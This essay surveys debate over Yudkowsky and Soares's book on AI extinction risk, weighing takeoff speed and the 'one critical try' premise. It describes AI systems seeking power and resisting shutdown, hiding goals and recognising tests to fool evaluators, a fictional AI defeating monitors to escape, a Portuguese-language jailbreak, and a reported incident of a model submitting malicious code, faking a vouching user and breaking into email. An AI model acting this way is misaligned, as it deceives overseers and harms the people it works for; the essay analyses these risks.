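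Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on the book's website, they compare this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. They say a civilization that thought a thousand times faster than ours likewise wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster.

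They argue that a clever enough AI would then try to shorten the remaining hour. It could run many tests at once, find a quicker test, or learn more from old results. It could also build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. They cite the Human Genome Project as a slow project that people sped up. It finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and mapped most of the genome in its final two years. They also note that careful thinkers could tell general relativity was right before the 1919 eclipse test, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

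These are good reasons to expect experiments to go faster, but they don't justify an estimate anywhere near a week. The Human Genome Project still took thirteen years, and researchers needed most of that time to develop the equipment that let them finish quickly. Einstein could work out a lot about gravity by thinking because it follows a few exact laws, but a cell has thousands of kinds of parts that affect one another, and nobody has equations that predict what it will do.

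In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) accepts that the methods Yudkowsky and Soares describe could bring very large speed-ups. He still thinks inventing microscopic self-replicating factories might be hard, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. This difficulty matters more in the newer scenarios than it did in 2008, because an AI like Sable has to act before it becomes a superintelligence.

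Almost nobody has tried to work out the times involved. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research, but less clear that such AIs could then build molecular machines within a year or two, as some forecasters expect. It suggests choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are and how fast they work, and estimating how long they would need to build it. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could do so within a few years, smarter ones could too.

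Epoch AI knew of only one public estimate of this kind, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers. He found that it could double in size within weeks, far faster than anything in today's economy, which suggests that physical growth needn't be slow once robots are common. But Binder's figure doesn't include the time an AI that had just escaped from a laboratory would need to get those robots.

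A longer takeover also gives people more time to notice it. Kraus finds the people in Sable's world strangely passive. Galvanic does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and a plague goes on for years without anybody suspecting an AI. People in the real world were already more careful in 2026, when AISI tested models before release and METR had staff inside Anthropic.

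Yudkowsky expects governments to react badly even when they can see a danger. In 2021 he cited Covid, saying that governments weren't hurrying to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. Covid only partly supports him, because governments had also closed borders, shut schools and paid for vaccines that arrived within a year. They had months to act, and they would also have months during a seizure like Sable's. Yudkowsky and Soares made it easier to believe that an AI could carry out a takeover by slowing it down, but the extra time also makes it harder to believe that nobody would stop it.

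## Does the case for catastrophe still need a sudden jump?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares have their fictional AI, Sable, win before any intelligence explosion to show that their case for catastrophe doesn't depend on one. Several reviewers who are themselves worried about AI thought the book still relied on a sudden jump, and that without one its title should be less certain.

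### The premises

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms quotes a list of the book's main points by the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Without the policy proposals, they come to five premises:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and somebody will eventually build it. This is unchanged since the 2000s, and much the same as what Good argued in 1965.
2. An AI's goals are independent of its intelligence, so a very clever AI need not care about people. This is also unchanged.
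3. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power and to remove anyone who might switch it off. This is unchanged too.
4. Nobody knows how to give a trained network the goals its makers want, and training it to be generally capable leaves it with strange goals of its own. The worry about getting goals right is old, but the explanation is new, because Yudkowsky used to expect programmers to design the AI.
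5. People get one critical try. If an AI able to take over the world has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct them afterwards. Yudkowsky already believed this in 2001, though he then relied on the speed of the takeoff to explain it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

None of the premises mentions how fast AI improves or requires a single AI. On the book's website, in a passage Harms quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether one dominant AI will emerge is "a hard call". Harms thinks Yudkowsky's default guess is still that the first AI to take off could seize everything, and that Yudkowsky considers an intelligence explosion at least somewhat likely. Both ideas used to be central to the argument, but Yudkowsky and Soares now treat them as things that may well happen.

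However, the fourth premise is about what people know how to do now, while the conclusion is about the day somebody builds a superintelligence. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), an AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, traces his main disagreement with their book to this gap. He says they switch between a version of their title that includes the condition that people use techniques like today's and one that leaves it out. He has a lot of sympathy for the version with the condition.

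Shlegeris argues that Yudkowsky and Soares need another premise if they no longer assume a sudden jump. They could assume that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, or that whatever changes before then won't help enough. Shlegeris made the first assumption until he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. He believes Yudkowsky and Soares now rely on the second and say almost nothing in its defence.

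The case for catastrophe used to assume a fast takeoff, which made it unnecessary to argue that people won't learn enough in time. If AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in a week, people will face it with whatever they knew the week before. But if the rise takes years, they may learn more along the way, so the case has to include a reason to think they still won't learn enough.

### Collier and Harms

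Collier attacked the fifth premise. She argued that people would have only one try if present AIs were so different from a superintelligence that studying them taught us nothing about it, and she saw no reason to expect such a difference without a sudden jump. She thought continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give people more than one try. She complained that fast takeoff gets only two sentences in the book's introduction, although AI had been improving along fairly predictable lines.

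Harms replied that people get only one try no matter how much they have learned. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it is useful, but if they miss, everyone dies. In his view, Yudkowsky thinks current alignment research is relevant but insufficient.

Harms also tried to give the strongest version of Collier's case, which is that people might practise on weaker AIs as a player in a computer game practises on weak enemies before facing the boss. He agreed that a long, slow period of practice would help, but argued that a failed takeover by a weak AI would not give anyone experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

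In the comments under his essay, Clara Collier withdrew part of her criticism. Her drafts had tried to distinguish an intelligence explosion from a fast takeoff and other kinds of sudden change, but she had published the most extreme wording, which she now considered inaccurate. She still thought the book's argument needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim to show that everyone will die, not just that everyone might. She would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of extinction is unacceptably high.

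She also objected to Harms defining the danger as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, because that definition assumes the AI can take over. She doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could, and thought the outcome would depend partly on how people responded.

The reply, apparently from Harms, conceded that the book doesn't prove that building superintelligence means certain death. He said he would raise an eyebrow at anyone who reached Yudkowsky's level of confidence just from reading it. He also refused to defend the title as applying only to present techniques, because what matters is how good alignment research will be when somebody builds a superintelligence.

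These concessions settle much of the original dispute. Harms is right that AI could kill everyone without a sudden jump, and Collier is right that it takes further argument to show this is nearly certain. They still disagreed about how likely people are to learn enough first.

### What changes overnight

Collier's best evidence for a hidden jump was the story of Sable, an AI that, as she read it, wakes up overnight with a new desire to escape and a new ability to do it. One commenter objected that only the ability was new, since models in the book had thought about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. Sable's engineers, not Sable, had designed it to reason in lists of numbers. They had combined about three technical advances in one training run, which the commenter considered normal for a new generation of models.

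Another commenter thought Collier was wrong about this detail but that her argument could be repaired. The change in Sable's thinking that defeats the company's monitors also makes it more capable, so the story contains a jump even if Sable didn't invent its own language. Shlegeris found another jump when the company suddenly runs Sable on far more chips at once than before. He would expect engineers to increase the number in steps, if only for practical reasons, but he added that a careless company probably wouldn't do well even if it did so.

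Collier's more general complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares call safety measures "clever tricks" and contrast them with an AI's "deep" capabilities, which they say win sooner or later. She thought these adjectives assumed the conclusion. The book does offer some evidence. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. That restraint was shallow, but companies could find the gap and extend the training. The example doesn't show that every restraint must fail once an AI is clever enough.

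Alexander, who recommends the book, also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI becoming dangerous too quickly for anyone to notice. He has argued with them about this and doesn't really understand why they expect it, so he referred readers to Soares's essay on the sharp left turn.

### MacAskill's missing years

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book skipped the most important period. He wrote that they seem to be discussing current models at one moment and an extremely powerful superintelligence the next. He thought it might take months or years to get from AI that can automate AI research to a true superintelligence, and that a lot could happen in between. Part of his review appears in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a LessWrong post that collects similar complaints.

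During that time, people could put huge numbers of AIs to work on alignment, and they would learn much more about what the first superintelligences will be like. MacAskill therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether humans can align a superintelligence by themselves. They would start with an AI slightly below human level, use it to help align one at human level, and then use both to help align the next.

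Bensinger defended the book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like Harms, he said that present work is insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill answered that this still leaves the question of how anyone can be so confident that all the work people do will be insufficient, including work done with help from AI and in whatever extra time they can gain.

A commenter asked the opposite question, why anyone should be confident that the work will be enough. That is a strong reason for caution, but someone who says that everyone will die has to show that success is very unlikely, whereas someone who wants governments to slow AI down has to show only a serious chance of failure.

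MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gave a range of 1% to 40%. His own estimate on a podcast had been 1% to 10%. He wanted people to try every measure that might help, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. Bensinger had thought he was fairly relaxed about the risk, and partly apologized after Shlegeris objected.

His best guess was that once AI does all AI research, the world will get three to five years of progress in one year. At that rate, getting from AGI to superintelligence would take 12 to 20 months if it would have taken five years at the old pace. He gave a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger explosion. He therefore still considers a sudden jump possible, but people would probably have some time to use the AIs he is counting on.

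The obvious weakness in his plan is that one AI in the series might secretly have other goals and pass them on to the next, while everybody relied on its work. A commenter on Shlegeris's review compared the plan to starting with alchemy and landing on the Moon at the first attempt about three years later, but after thinking about it for a while now considered it only moderately crazy. Another commenter expected AIs to be able to align their successors but still put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 50% if people spent only a small share of their effort on safety.

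### One critical try, many lessons

In a remark quoted in MacAskill's review, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He disagrees with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and thinks Yudkowsky often treats the two claims as the same.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that Christiano has misstated the second claim, and that Yudkowsky thinks only that people can't learn *enough*. One commenter on Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* explains the difference with the example of a painter who wonders whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Telling the painter that sales bring in money doesn't answer the question, because the painter needs to know how much money they bring in and how much the rent is.

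In this invented example, people with no practice would have a 90% chance of failing at the one critical try. Each earlier model they study removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The table shows how strongly the chance of failure depends on the number of models they study and the share of risk each one removes.

| Share of the remaining risk removed by each model | No earlier models | 3 earlier models | 9 earlier models |
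|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| 20% | 90% | 46% | 12% |

Every case has only one critical try, but the risk ranges from 12% to 90%. Gradual progress gives people more practice but not a second try, and how much the practice helps depends on how well its lessons carry over to an AI that could take over.

Yudkowsky opens his essay with Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in 1976 and worked for six years before its battery began to fail. Engineers could still update its software from Earth, and in 1982 they sent commands meant to help the battery. By mistake, the commands overwrote the data the probe used to point its antenna at Earth. NASA permanently lost contact and could not send a correction. The example shows that years of success with a system don't make the next mistake reversible. But Viking 1 was also NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it landed safely because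 of what engineers had learned from other spacecraft and from tests on Earth.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about MacAskill and others gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in one of its boosters. Good engineering usually advances in small steps, but a seal that fails to hold back hot gas can destroy the whole vehicle at once. Gradual progress can give people warnings, but they may not act on them. Engineers had found damaged seals after several earlier flights, and NASA kept flying anyway.

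People most need to learn what an AI would do if it could win, but this may also be the hardest thing to learn from weaker AIs, because their good behaviour doesn't show it. Harms thinks the first really dangerous AI might also be the first to put much effort into scheming. Models can also detect when they are being tested. Christiano says AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

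So Yudkowsky and Soares still need a sudden change, but it can be in the AI's behaviour rather than its ability. This is a real answer to critics who think gradual progress must bring gradual danger. The argument depends on the AI having goals it would fight for, hiding them successfully in every earlier test, and judging correctly when it can win. All three are possible, but a smooth rise in ability doesn't make any of them certain.

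Some models have already misbehaved long before they could take over. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), in the GitHub incident of July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code, invented a second user to vouch for it, and broke into the maintainer's email. A model that was scheming patiently would not have given itself away for so little. People survived this failure and could study it, which is the kind of practice Collier and MacAskill have in mind.

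There may also be a stage when AIs could win but wouldn't be certain to. Suppose three AIs attempt a takeover in turn, with chances of success of 10%, 20% and 30%. The chance that people survive all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Collier would be right that there was more than one shot, since people could learn from each failed attempt. But that isn't much comfort when any of the attempts could succeed.

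The risk doesn't end after one success either, because people have to prevent a takeover by every later AI capable of one. If twenty such AIs each had an independent 2% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one did would be about 33%. But a commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that once a friendly AI is powerful enough, people could probably run a misaligned one without it doing much harm. That would make the first critical try matter more than the later ones.

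### Christiano's three years

Christiano was for many years the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. Field reports that in November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He also saw meaningful risks in the next six to twelve months.

According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards. This is a weaker claim than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shlegeris also doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily kill everyone.

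Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time if development didn't slow down. If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, the two numbers suggest that he gives a superintelligence roughly a 30% chance of taking over. This calculation is rough because the 10% allows for some precautions and the one-in-three does not. Yudkowsky and Soares would put that chance close to 100%. The two sides still disagree sharply about whether people could control a superintelligence, but both positions imply that the next few years are extremely dangerous.

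Christiano still thinks speed matters, though. He told Patel that people would quite likely lose control at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion, and that slowing down in the middle of one would be costly and painful. Someone might also steal a model that a company was holding back, so he wanted companies to pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets.

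The new forecast is compatible with his 2022 forecast, in which he already expected a gradual transition to be fairly fast. It shows that a gradualist can think catastrophe quite likely without expecting a single leap, as long as gradual progress leads to change too fast for people to keep up with.

Christiano also expected lessons from current models to help. According to Patel's summary, he thinks better ways of grading models and stopping them from cheating will work for the next few generations, but no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. In the table's terms, he thinks practice helps but doubts that it removes enough of the risk.

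Some people who think catastrophe is unlikely are still alarmed. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk of extinction from AI at 2.6% and called the situation very dire. In a 2026 reply, Harms disagreed with the estimate but thought the blogger was right about the most important part. A 2.6% chance that everyone dies is a reason for strong measures, even for someone who finds the argument for a 95% chance unconvincing.

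### Did the conclusion ever move?

Collier's most serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares would have reached the same conclusion whatever happened. She writes that modern AI is completely different from what Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, "yet nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". She accuses them of using facts about present AI only when those facts help their case, and otherwise relying on pure theory.

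This goes too far as a description of their history. Yudkowsky founded his institute to build a superintelligence, as Collier herself notes, and in 2006 he still thought that people could make one Friendly. In 2025 he and Soares advised against building one at all, and wanted to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best 2024 AI chips without international monitoring.

The belief that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone stayed the same. That belief shouldn't depend on how people build the AI, although the method should affect how likely anyone thinks such an AI is.

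Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), defends Yudkowsky and Soares on similar grounds. He says they have considered the new developments and explained why these don't change the central argument. He thinks both are overconfident but that their argument doesn't depend on their confidence. He also reports that Byrnes agrees with about 90% of the book and considers its conclusions overdetermined, meaning that more than one reason is sufficient to accept them. If so, the conclusions could still hold even if one premise failed.

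The psychologist Gary Marcus made a related objection to the story of Sable, arguing that a long series of unlikely steps is very unlikely overall. Mowshowitz answered that Sable has alternatives at each stage and can recover when a plan fails, which is a fair defence of the story. That defence works less well for the five premises, because the argument for near-certain doom needs all of them. If they were independent and each were 90% likely, the chance that all five were true would be 59%. To reach 95%, each would have to be about 99% likely. The premises are not really independent, and people could still lose to AI in some other way if one of them turned out to be false. Even so, a forecast of near-certain extinction leaves little room for doubt about any premise.

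The charge of failing to update is more convincing for good news. Jeffrey Ladish, another AI safety researcher, thought Collier had misunderstood the book, but he agreed with her about one possible failure to update. Ladish wrote that because AI didn't race from the village idiot to Einstein, as Yudkowsky had expected, people might be able to use AIs that are not yet strongly superhuman to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky has conceded the point about speed. The slower pace gives people extra years to practice, so it should have made him somewhat more hopeful, unless he thinks they can do almost nothing useful with that time.

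He could reasonably think other news outweighs it. People can't read the networks they train, companies are racing one another, and models have learned to recognize tests. But his old picture mainly left out the years that AI has spent near human ability. He and his critics now disagree most about how much people can learn in those years.
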